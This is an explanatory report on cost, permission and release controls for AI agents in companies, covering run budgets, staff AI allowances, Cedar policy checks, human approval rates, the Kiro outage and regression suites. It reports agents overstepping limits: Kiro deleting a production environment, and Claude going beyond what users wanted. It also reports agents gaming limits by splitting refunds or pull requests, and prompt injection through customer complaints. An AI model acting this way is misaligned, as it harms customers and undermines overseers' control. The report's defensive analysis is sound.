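Without the last policy, a 50,000-token tool result that stays in the prompt for 100 more steps adds $25 to an uncached run at $5 per million tokens.

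Switching to a cheaper model partway through can raise the cost of a run because the new model can't use the old model's cache. If a run with a 100,000-token prompt moves from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first call costs about 26 cents, compared with about 7 cents if it had stayed on Opus. Later calls are cheaper on Sonnet, but the switch saves money only if the run continues for about five more steps, and a run near the end of its budget may not.

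Agents in the same run have to share one ledger, as a bug in an early version of TokenOps shows. A research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes, each with its own counter in memory. Both counters started at zero, so a run with a $2 cap could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft moved the count to a single ledger that both agents read and write.

That fixed the test case, in which the research agent finishes before the summariser starts. It may not be enough for agents that run at the same time, because by default TokenOps reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger only after each call. Two agents can then act on an old balance. A stricter mode reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short delay.

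### The TokenOps test

In 27 scored trials, Microsoft compared runs under TokenOps with runs without controls. With TokenOps, the mean cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of trials that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26.

The fall in cost is large, but the test strongly favored TokenOps. Microsoft tested its own system and didn't compare it with a step cap or an ordinary budget, so some of the saving might have come from much simpler controls. The success measure also includes the cap, so a run without controls that solved its task for slightly more than the cap would count as a failure, and a poor answer produced under the cap could count as a success.

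TokenOps can steer a run by telling the agent to "answer from what you have". Microsoft's demonstration deliberately garbles the search results and masks the prices, so an agent that follows this instruction may well make up the prices. Microsoft doesn't report how many answers were correct or how often the system halted a run that would have succeeded. The 27 trials without controls cost $1.84 in total, so the test also provides little evidence about runs that cost tens of dollars each.

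### Can a gateway budget a run?

According to its documentation, LiteLLM's gateway can limit both the dollars spent and the number of model calls per session, using the same session identifier. The limits apply across all of an agent's keys, and the gateway can reject calls that arrive without the identifier. Microsoft, however, presents run budgets as something gateways can't provide, since "the gateway's unit of accounting is the key" and a run may use several keys. TokenOps also depends on an identifier that travels with the run, so the two approaches are more similar than Microsoft suggests. Microsoft's reference list mentions LiteLLM's session budgets, but its comparison table omits them.

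LiteLLM adds the cost to the session budget after each call, so a run can exceed its limit. Its sample error message shows $5.0032 spent against a limit of $5.00. The counter expires after an hour by default, so a longer run may get a fresh budget unless the team changes the setting. The team sets the limit for each agent, so it should test whether two agents with the same identifier share one counter or repeat the TokenOps bug.

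Some of LiteLLM's other budgets depend on settings that are easy to overlook. If a team sets a budget for the whole gateway but connects no database, the gateway logs one warning at startup and keeps serving requests past the limit. An optional strict mode enforces the ceiling by refusing requests when it can't verify spending, but a database fault can then stop every agent that has a budget.

A company whose agents already send all their calls through a gateway can reasonably start by setting session budgets in the gateway. TokenOps is a better fit if the company also wants to change a run's course, because its wrapper covers tools as well as model calls. For agents hosted by Anthropic, Anthropic's own budget is the simplest choice, and all of a session's threads share it.

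### Whether the money bought a correct answer

No ceiling shows whether a run was worth its cost. An agent can stay well under budget and still classify a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that combines cost and accuracy:

```
cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt is correct
```

A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and is right 20 per cent of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.50. One that costs $0.30 and is right 90 per cent of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.33, so it is cheaper per correct answer. If a model is never right, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues also compare cost-of-pass with the cost of hiring an expert, which shows when a person would be cheaper.

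They used the measure to test whether common ways of spending more on an answer are worth the money. Taking a majority vote among three or four answers brought no economic gain on any of six sets of questions. Having the model revise its own answer helped on two of them, by 25 and 7 per cent. Microsoft cites the paper for the view that extra spending eventually stops being worthwhile, but the experiments used single questions and models from 2024 and early 2025. The levelling-off that Bai and colleagues found is more direct evidence about agents.

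The TokenOps test leaves out one part of the formula, the chance of a correct answer. A ceiling lowers the cost of an attempt, but it can also lower that chance by stopping runs that would have succeeded. Since the mean cost fell to about a fifth, the cost per correct answer also fell as long as the controlled runs kept more than about a fifth of the correct answers.

That is a very low bar, because cost-of-pass counts only the wasted tokens when an answer is wrong. It also assumes someone can recognise a correct answer. When agents act on the world, the harm from their mistakes can be much larger than the model bill. TokenOps saved about 5 cents per run in Microsoft's test, so one wrong refund of $1,299 would cancel the savings from about 24,000 runs.

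## Spending limits on staff and teams

A run budget limits the cost of one task, but someone who starts 300 tasks a month with a budget of $5 each can still spend $1,500. An allowance is a cost ceiling on the total a person, team or department spends over a period. It doesn't limit the cost of a single run, so one runaway agent can use up its owner's monthly allowance.

Many limits that companies call caps don't stop employees from spending more. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes talks with more than 50 business customers about their AI spending. Most had a hard cap, but the most experienced tended to use soft limits. One cybersecurity company set monthly limits of $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. Employees who exceed their limit talk to a manager but keep access. A soft limit is closer to an alert than to a cost ceiling, so it won't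 stop an agent that loops over a weekend.

### Working out who spent the money

To limit a department's spending, a company has to know which model calls belong to that department. A gateway or provider can record each call under a key or login, which the company then matches to a team. This fails if ten people share a key. Calls from shared agents are harder to assign, because the engineers who run a refund agent may not belong to the department whose customers it serves, and somebody has to decide which department pays. At Meta, individual employees and teams could neither see nor control their own consumption, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*.

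Bills from different vendors also use different units, such as tokens, credits or seats. FOCUS, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, is an open format that gives the charges on these bills the same column names, so a company can add them up in one table. (FinOps is the practice of managing spending on cloud computing and other technology.) The company still can't tell which employee was behind a call unless someone recorded that when the call went out.

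Uber also tracks why its bill changes. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes calculating how much each factor contributed to a change, one factor at a time. Suppose a department had 100 users who each made 1,000 requests at 2 cents, and now has 200 users who each make 1,500 requests at 1.5 cents. The bill rises from $2,000 to $4,500. The new users and the extra requests each added $2,000, and the lower cost per request saved $1,500. These amounts add up to the total change, but each one depends on the order in which the factors are calculated. If the lower cost per request comes first, it saves only $500, so a company should use the same order every month.

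Once a company knows each team's costs, it can just report them or deduct them from the team's budget. Deducting them, known as internal billing, gives the team a reason to care about what it spends. A large US airline that Huang and colleagues interviewed sets aside a share of each project's expected revenue for expenses, which now include tokens as well as travel and contractors.

A department can also pool its money, for instance as prepaid credits that everyone draws on. Suppose ten engineers have $1,500 each, nine of them use $300 each and the tenth needs $4,000. Together they need $6,700 of the $15,000 total, but with individual allowances the tenth engineer would have to stop at $1,500. A pool avoids this, but it also lets one looping agent spend everyone's money, so pools need run budgets even more than individual allowances do.

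### How leaderboards rewarded consumption

Before limiting AI use, several companies encouraged employees to use it as much as possible. Uber had leaderboards that ranked engineers by how much AI they used, according to The Information. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by token use and that Meta counted AI use in performance reviews.

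At Meta, an employee built a dashboard called "Claudeconomics" that ranked the top 250 users. Staff competed for titles such as "Token Legend". According to Huang and colleagues, some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Fortune (2026) put the dashboard's total at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

Ranking employees by token use rewards inefficiency because long agent runs resend so much text. In the earlier cost example, an employee whose agent took 200 steps would score 285 times as high as a colleague whose agent finished the same job in 10.

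It is unclear how much this cost Meta. The Pragmatic Engineer's *'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend* estimated $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and possibly more than $100 million after discounts. At the $5 per million tokens that Fortune used, 60 trillion tokens would cost $300 million. If nearly all of them were cached input at a tenth of that price, they would cost about $30 million.

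The leaderboard may still have done what Meta wanted. A long-serving engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer that more AI use was probably the real goal. A ranking is an easy way to get people to try a new tool, but it keeps rewarding consumption after everyone has tried it. The dashboard disappeared within days of the press coverage. The Pragmatic Engineer writes that Meta abolished it, while Meta told Fortune that the employee took it down without being asked.

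### Uber in 2026

Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April. "The budget I thought I would need is blown away already," its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information. The overrun was partly a forecasting error. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

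Uber then limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June. The limit covered only agentic coding software, and an engineer who had spent $1,500 on Claude Code that month could still spend another $1,500 on Cursor. Some later accounts, including Landymore's, leave out "per tool", which makes the limit look stricter than it was. Uber also approved requests for more money case by case, according to Huang and colleagues.

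Willison considers the limit a rational response. He estimates that an engineer using two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11 per cent of the $330,000 median pay of Uber's software engineers in the United States.

By August, Uber had a different design, which Medisetty describes. Each engineer has one spending tier across all interactive tools, which closes the gap between tools, and agents that run unattended have separate tiers. Engineers see a running cost in their terminal and get alerts at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of expected spending, and a manager can approve a higher tier. Medisetty presents the design as a way to avoid strict caps, so it is probably a softer limit than the June rule.

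Uber's weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and August, while total AI spending stayed roughly stable from April. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34 per cent from its peak. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) is right about unit costs, but total spending levelled off at a high level rather than falling. If the annual budget ran out in four months and each later month costs at least the average of those four, Uber will spend at least three times its original budget this year.

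Naga credits engineering for the fall in costs. In a post quoted in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026), Naga wrote that costs fell "not because we've restricted access". This is hard to confirm because Uber introduced its limits in the same months as its technical changes.

### Meta, Citi, Accenture and Apple

The other large companies in the news chose different periods and different consequences:

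| Company | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, June | $1,500 per person, per tool, per month | Approval case by case |
| Accenture | $29 per person per month from central funds | A project or team pays |
| Apple | $200 per day for some engineers | Exceptions for heavier users |
| Meta | Budgets and allocations planned from 2027 | Planned limits and alerts |

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) summarises a June staff memo that The Information obtained. According to the memo, Meta was building a platform to track each worker's AI spending in real time, set budgets and limits, and send automatic alerts about unusual spikes. The Decoder reported that the memo also included a warning that internal use was on course to cost billions in 2026. Bratton and Holmes, in *AT&T Throttles Some Employees' AI Usage as 'Tokenminimizing' Arrives*, reported that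 Meta was already limiting what employees spent on services from Anthropic and other providers.

404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive* discusses Citi, Amazon, Adobe and Atlassian, and is based on leaks from companies that were trying to limit AI use. Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude, and some companies cut off access to certain models. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month.

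Accenture's case is the most disputed. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) quotes an internal announcement of new funding rules from 1 October. The company would pay $29 a month per person centrally, and employees who used more would have to find a project or team to pay for the rest. A premium plan included $250 of usage a week, or nearly $1,100 a month, but many employees weren't on it. Some had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month, and one reported losing access to Claude entirely.

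Accenture told Forbes that reports of "a firm limit on our people's access to AI tools each month" were incorrect and that the $29 "was used to demonstrate one part of the funding ...". *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) quotes this reply and finds the design sensible. The denial is consistent with the announcement, which limits what headquarters pays but not total spending. However, employees who get no project funding are still limited to $29. The headline's claim that employees "can now spend only $29" is true only for them.

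Apple sets daily limits on employees' AI spending. In October, it lowered the limit for some engineers from $300 to $200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. Heavier users can get exceptions, according to Levytam's *Apple Cuts Employee AI Budgets, With Further Reductions Planned* (2026). Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) reports that Apple was considering limits as low as $100 and had capped some teams at $25.

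A daily cap of $200 allows $4,200 of spending over 21 working days, well above Uber's limit for one tool. It also limits the damage from accidents better than a monthly cap, since a runaway agent can use up only one day's budget and the engineer can work again the next day. However, an engineer who needs $600 on one day and nothing on the next two has to ask for an exception, while a monthly allowance of the same total size would cover it.

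Spending caps vary so much between companies that no standard seems to exist. Huang and colleagues found caps from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at Workday and Stripe. Some of the manufacturer's heaviest users spent their $250 in four days. Others got around the cap by drafting in Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot, which didn't count towards the allowance, before switching to a metered tool.

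### Cheaper models and less waste

An allowance gives staff a reason to save, and a company can also make a cheaper model the default. One travel-technology company in Huang and colleagues' interviews changed its default from Claude Opus to the cheaper Claude Sonnet, but anyone can still select Opus. Uber gives sub-agents a cheaper model by default because their tasks are narrow and well defined. Choosing the model before a run starts also avoids the expense of switching partway through, which loses the cache.

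A cheaper model saves nothing if it needs several attempts or misses errors. Uber tested models for its code-review agent on real code changes with known bugs, comparing the bugs they found, their false alarms and the cost per review. According to Medisetty, the new model was more accurate and much cheaper. Few companies have enough code changes to build such a test easily, but testing models on even a small set of past tasks is better than choosing by price alone.

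Uber also pays for longer caching. Anthropic charges twice the normal input price to store text for an hour instead of five minutes. At $5 per million input tokens, storing a 100,000-token conversation costs $1.00 for an hour or about 63 cents for five minutes, and reusing it costs 5 cents. If an engineer takes one ten-minute break, the five-minute cache expires and the conversation must be stored again, for a total of $1.25, compared with $1.05 for the one-hour cache.

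Such savings lower the price of each task but don't limit total spending. Rogelberg cites a brief in which the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 per cent. These figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

### The case against rationing

Spending allowances limit a company's losses while it learns what AI tools are worth. They also make the bill predictable and give employees a reason to notice an agent that is wasting money.

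In the Fortune article *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) and co-author Joe Mohen argue that companies should ask what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, rather than how many tokens each employee may have. In their main example, an agency quoted $60,000 for a website, but three employees who had never built one made it in three days for a few hundred dollars in tokens. A typical office worker who asks 30 questions a day costs only about $6 a month, so a cap on everyone mostly restricts people who cost little. They also argue that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from falling behind.

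The example leaves out nine days of wages, though the saving would probably still be large. A bigger weakness is that it was chosen because it went well, so it doesn't show how many other projects spent a few hundred dollars and produced nothing. The only evidence that the website was better than the agency's proposal is the opinion of Cohen, who runs a company called AI Economics, and Mohen, who chairs a robotics company.

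Rationing also has drawbacks. Cohen cites guidance that Accenture published in July, three months before its own funding change. Accenture advised companies against blanket cuts and reported that in nearly every deployment, fewer than 10 per cent of users and workflows accounted for most of the bill. In some of Accenture's environments, hundreds of requests to lift individual limits arrived each day, and each request takes up an employee's and a manager's time.

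The two sides differ mainly on whether a company can measure what its spending produces. The website had a quoted price, so a few hundred dollars was clearly a bargain, yet a $250 cap might have blocked the spending. Most work has no quoted price to compare with. The Information reported that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that the costs become "harder to justify" without a direct line from spending to useful features. Heavy use doesn't show that the work is valuable. In 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, Accenture's strategy lead for agents says that internal data showed non-engineers driving much of the token use, and the leaked recording includes the example of converting PDFs to slides.

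Project budgets therefore make sense for work whose value somebody can estimate, and allowances with quick exceptions make sense for everything else. Uber similarly measures its unattended agents by results, such as the cost per merged pull request (a code change that the team has accepted), and checks how often engineers later reverse those changes. But an agent can cut its cost per pull request by two thirds without producing anything more if it splits one change into three pull requests.

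## Permissions and human approval

Budgets and allowances limit what agents spend on models, but not what they do with their tools. Controlling tool use involves identity (which agent is acting), authority (what that agent may do) and approval (a person's consent to one particular action). These are easy to confuse, and a company can get one right but fail at another. For example, its logs may record which agent deleted a database, even though that agent should never have had access to it.

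### Whose credentials the agent uses

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's credentials. A coding agent that runs in an engineer's terminal can then do almost anything the engineer can, including things the task doesn't need, and the logs record both the agent's actions and the engineer's under the engineer's name.

Giving the agent an ordinary employee account isn't much better. Microsoft advises against it in the documentation for Entra Agent ID, its identity service for agents. Sign-in rules for people, such as a second factor or an approved device, fail for agents, and routine reviews of staff access may remove an agent's access by mistake. Entra instead has a separate type of identity for agents, with its own log entries and a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The agent proves who it is with an access token, a temporary digital pass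 that has nothing to do with the tokens models read. It can act as itself or for a signed-in user:

| | Acts as itself | Acts for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the access token names | The agent | The user, with the agent as the actor |
| Who consents to the access | An administrator | The user or an administrator |
| What the agent can reach | Possibly data across the whole organisation | The user's own data |
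| Main risk | Users get at data through the agent that they couldn't open themselves | The agent misuses access that the user rightly has |

The refund agent has to act under its own identity because customers have no right to call the refund API, so its limits must come from the company's rules. An agent that answers employees' questions about their own records should act on the employee's behalf. In an example from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, an agent queries a personnel application with an access token limited to that purpose, and the company doesn't have to relax its existing rules. AgentCore keeps such credentials in a vault that, according to AWS, releases them only to the combination of agent and user that obtained them.

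### Short-lived credentials, least privilege and delegation

A stolen access token is useful only until it expires. Entra can also create an identity for a single task and delete it when the task ends. But obtaining tokens still requires longer-lived credentials. According to Microsoft, an Entra agent has no password or key of its own. Instead, the company creates all agents of one kind from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials and obtains access tokens for them. Compass Security (2026) points out that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent under it. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints for agents that don't share the same servers, files and secrets, so that stolen credentials for one can't be used to control the others.

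Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task needs. In the refund system, the policy agent needs to read orders, the verifier needs to read refund statuses, and only the tool agent needs to issue refunds. With permissions limited this way, a hidden instruction in a customer's complaint can mislead the policy agent but can't make it issue a refund. The instruction may still lead to a refund if the tool agent pays whatever the policy agent recommends. Wang and colleagues list this type of failure, in which a compromised agent causes other agents to take unauthorised actions.

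Least privilege is harder to apply to agents with open-ended tasks. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that an agent may discover the APIs it needs as it works, so nobody can list its permissions in advance. The paper treats token exchange as a starting point. A main agent could trade its access token for narrower ones and pass one to each sub-agent.

A narrowly scoped token doesn't show whether the user wanted the task done. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks as if the user had requested it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check before the handover, when it is still possible to tell that the task came from the main agent rather than the user. A second check reviews the sub-agent's actions when it returns its results, but can only add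 a warning.

### One tool call at a policy check

A model can't reliably tell commands from data, so AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating it as an untrusted actor and checking its actions from outside. AgentCore's policy check, which AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March, runs at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* happens to use a refund tool as its example. Its rule is in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions, and looks like this with the long names shortened:

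```
permit (principal,
        action == process_refund,
        resource == refund_gateway)
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the context contains the arguments of the call. A request to refund $1,299 goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls `process_refund` with an amount of 1,299, and the gateway holds the call.
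2. The gateway passes the caller, the tool and the arguments to the policy engine.
3. The engine compares them with every rule. It refuses the call if any `forbid` rule matches. Otherwise it allows the call if at least one `permit` rule matches, and refuses it if none does.
4. Because 1,299 is not below 1,000, no `permit` rule matches. The gateway refuses the call, and the refund API never receives it.

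The rule would allow a $500 refund. To keep the tutorial simple, AWS turns off the check on who is calling, and the rule accepts any caller, so anyone who can reach the gateway could issue themselves a $999 refund. The rule also covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the agent has the refund API's key, it can call the API directly, so the key should be stored where the agent can't read it.

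Cedar can allow or refuse a call, but it can't request a person's approval. A team can add this with an approval tool that asks someone and returns the answer. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if such a tool has returned an approval within the past hour for the same stock and quantity. Without the match on stock and quantity, an agent could use the approval of one sale for another. The rule accepts whatever the tool returns, so the person's answer has to reach the tool through a channel that the agent can't write to.

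### A policy for the refund agent

Suppose a company handles 10,000 refunds on a normal day, worth $300,000 in total. A small policy for its refund agent might look like this:

```
for each refund call, in this order:
  refuse  if the caller is not the tool agent
  refuse  if the amount is more than the customer paid for the order,
          minus earlier refunds
  refuse  if today's refunds, with this one, exceed $400,000
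  ask     if the amount exceeds $500
  ask     if this customer's refunds over 30 days, with this one,
          exceed $800
  allow   everything else
```

A refund of $1,299 needs a person's approval. If the agent splits it into three refunds of $433, each is under the limit for a single refund. The first goes through, but the second brings the customer's total to $866, which is over the limit per customer, so a person has to decide. Lowering the customer limit to $500 would remove any advantage from splitting, but people would have to review more refunds for honest customers who return things often.

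Splitting a fraud across accounts works better. A group with 125 accounts could claim $800 on each for goods that weren't faulty. The $100,000 total would just fit under the daily limit on a normal day. That limit has to be set above the level of ordinary business, so it only stops large losses.

Enforcing the daily and customer limits also requires a record of earlier actions, which Cedar lacks because it evaluates each request separately. InfoQ (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that lets a rule refer to earlier actions. In AgentCore, Dogwood rules can require a previous approval or add up amounts, but they cover only actions in the same session and at most the last 24 hours. The calling program chooses the session identifier, and totals start from zero in each new session. If the refund system opens a session for each request, the rules check each of three $433 refunds to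 a customer as if it were the first.

The totals should therefore come from the payments database. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS walkthrough republished by HKU SPACE, includes a step that adds information to each request before the policy check. A team could use this step to look up the customer's total. Two simultaneous refunds could still both read the old total, so the database needs reservations like those for agents that share a run budget.

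Suppose the agent is also allowed to update a customer's bank details. A thief who has broken into a customer's account asks it to change the bank details and then to refund $450 on a real order. Both actions are routine and within the limits, but together they send the money to the thief. Dividing them between two agents wouldn't help, since each would do its part. The policy also needs to require a person's approval for a refund if the bank details changed in the past week. The date of the change should come from the customer's record, because the thief may request the refund in a new session. But someone has to foresee each such combination, and an agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs.

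Rules can also contain mistakes that are hard to see. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, written by AWS engineers and republished by HKU SPACE, gives sample rules for an agent that trades shares. One `permit` rule requires a recent price, another requires a total below $60,000, and a third requires a person's approval for trades of $25,000 or more. A single matching `permit` is enough to allow a trade, so an agent with a recent price could make a $30,000 trade that nobody had approved. Writing the limits as `forbid` rules, or as conditions of one `permit` rule, would fix this problem. The rule for the total has a separate mistake, as it adds up a field from price lookups instead of trades. A team can find such mistakes by testing cases that the policy should refuse, and AgentCore can log a rule's decisions before the team lets the rule block anything.

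### Do people examine what they approve?

The rules in the refund policy can't establish whether a product was really defective. An approval gate lets a person consider this before the refund is paid, which is important because repairs made after a run don't undo unsafe actions. It also makes somebody responsible for the decision. These benefits depend on people examining what they approve.

The best approval figures come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests they read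 those more closely, though people also reject plans because they prefer another approach.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and at some point replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a second model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

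The testers had less at stake than engineers working on their own systems, so the true rate at work may well be higher. The fall over a session may also be partly due to the kind of person who gets through 50 requests quickly. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap. The people added little to the automatic check, refusing only six commands that it had let through. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

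The automatic check does worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9 to 30 per cent. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history.

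Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off, so requiring approval for every action can leave an agent with no human check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 5 per cent of terminal users have a standing rule that allows any command.

### Asking less often

The usual reply is that people should watch the agent's work instead of approving every step, and give consent only for consequential actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some support to the first part. New users of Claude Code automatically approved all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns (here, stretches of work between a user's messages). Anthropic interprets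 this as a sign that experienced users supervise actively instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late to prevent an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

Consequential actions are rare enough to make selective approval practical. In nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. About half of all the calls came from software engineering, so other kinds of work may have a higher share of irreversible actions. *Towards an Agent Operating System* proposes classifying tool calls as reversible, compensable by a later action, or irreversible, and requiring higher authority for irreversible calls.

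If a person takes two minutes to review a refund, reviewing all 10,000 of the refund agent's refunds would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 full-time reviewers. If only 2 per cent of refunds need human approval, one reviewer can check each day's refunds in under seven hours.

Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't guarantee that people will review them better. Anthropic's testers missed 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. Each request should show the consequences of the call as well as the call itself, such as "pay $1,299 to a bank account added yesterday; this is the customer's third refund this month". A company can also measure how well its reviewers do by occasionally planting a request they should refuse, as Anthropic did, with the actual payment disabled.

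Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its test measured how people respond to routine requests, not how well they review a change when reviewing is their job, so the result doesn't contradict the recommendation.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them, with the same permissions, and that nobody else had to approve the changes.

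Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says an engineer's role was misconfigured, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but it hasn't said publicly whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the requests off. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

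Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion, whatever Kiro decided. Gizmodo replies that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it here. Kiro chose the deletion from the actions its permissions allowed. Many engineers have more access than they need, and companies rely on their judgement not to use it. An agent given the same access may not have the same judgement. Both the permissions and the agent were at fault, but the permissions are easier to fix, because a company can remove the right to delete an environment more reliably than it can train an agent never to try.

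After the outage, AWS began requiring a second engineer's review for access to production systems. The Decoder sees some tension between this requirement and the explanation that user error caused the outage, but a second reviewer is a normal remedy for human mistakes. Whether it works depends on how closely the reviewer reads the request.

The dispute continued in March, when Amazon held a meeting to examine further incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. In February, it had also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A company can check such a claim only if its records distinguish agents' actions from engineers' actions, which is difficult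 when agents work under engineers' names.

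## Testing and gradual release of new versions

A company sets an agent's permissions and approval rules to suit how the agent behaves at the time. A new prompt or model can suddenly change that behaviour. The refund system failed this way when its policy agent started returning different field names.

### What counts as a version

An agent's version includes everything that determines its behaviour: the model and its settings, the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the permissions and the memory. A change to any of these counts as a release, because it can break a task that used to work.

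*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank separately numbers the parts of its agents' prompts, including instructions, routines and tool descriptions. When the bank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent began replying without first looking up the customer's data. GPT-4.1 had inferred that step, but GPT-5 followed the prompt more literally, and adding one instruction fixed the problem.

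A provider can also change an agent's behaviour without telling anyone. Willison (2025) reported that a faulty upgrade of Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours while its version number stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a misconfiguration from the same days that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Customers can't hold back a release like that, but they can notice it sooner by running their tests every day, even when they haven't changed anything.

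An agent that writes to its own memory changes with every run, which makes it harder to define a version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a new version not change itself during a trial release, since it would no longer be the version that passed the tests. If it has to adapt, each changed form should normally count as a new version.

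### A fixed set of test tasks

A regression suite is a set of tasks that the agent already handles, which a team reruns after each change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and checking the final result rather than each step, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody expected. The suite also needs cases where the agent should not act. For example, if a refund agent is tested only on customers who qualify for a refund, a version that refunds everybody would pass. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running the suite automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

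A new version can raise the total score and still break tasks that the old version passed. If the score rises from 90 to 92 out of 100 tasks, the new version may have fixed ten tasks and broken eight. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore counts newly broken tasks separately from newly fixed ones. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which the two versions' results differ. A split of ten to eight could easily occur by chance.

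Test sets also become outdated. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that a version validated on past work may not handle current work, as users and tools change. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, each fixed failure gets a permanent test, and obsolete tests are retired only after a review, so nobody can drop a failing test to get a release through. But a suite that grows only from past failures becomes less representative of ordinary work, so it makes sense to add a random sample of recent runs.

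Some tests are faulty from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on the CORE-Bench benchmark, then 95 per cent after Anthropic fixed faults in the tests and made the program that runs the model less restrictive. One test had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991.

### Why one pass proves little

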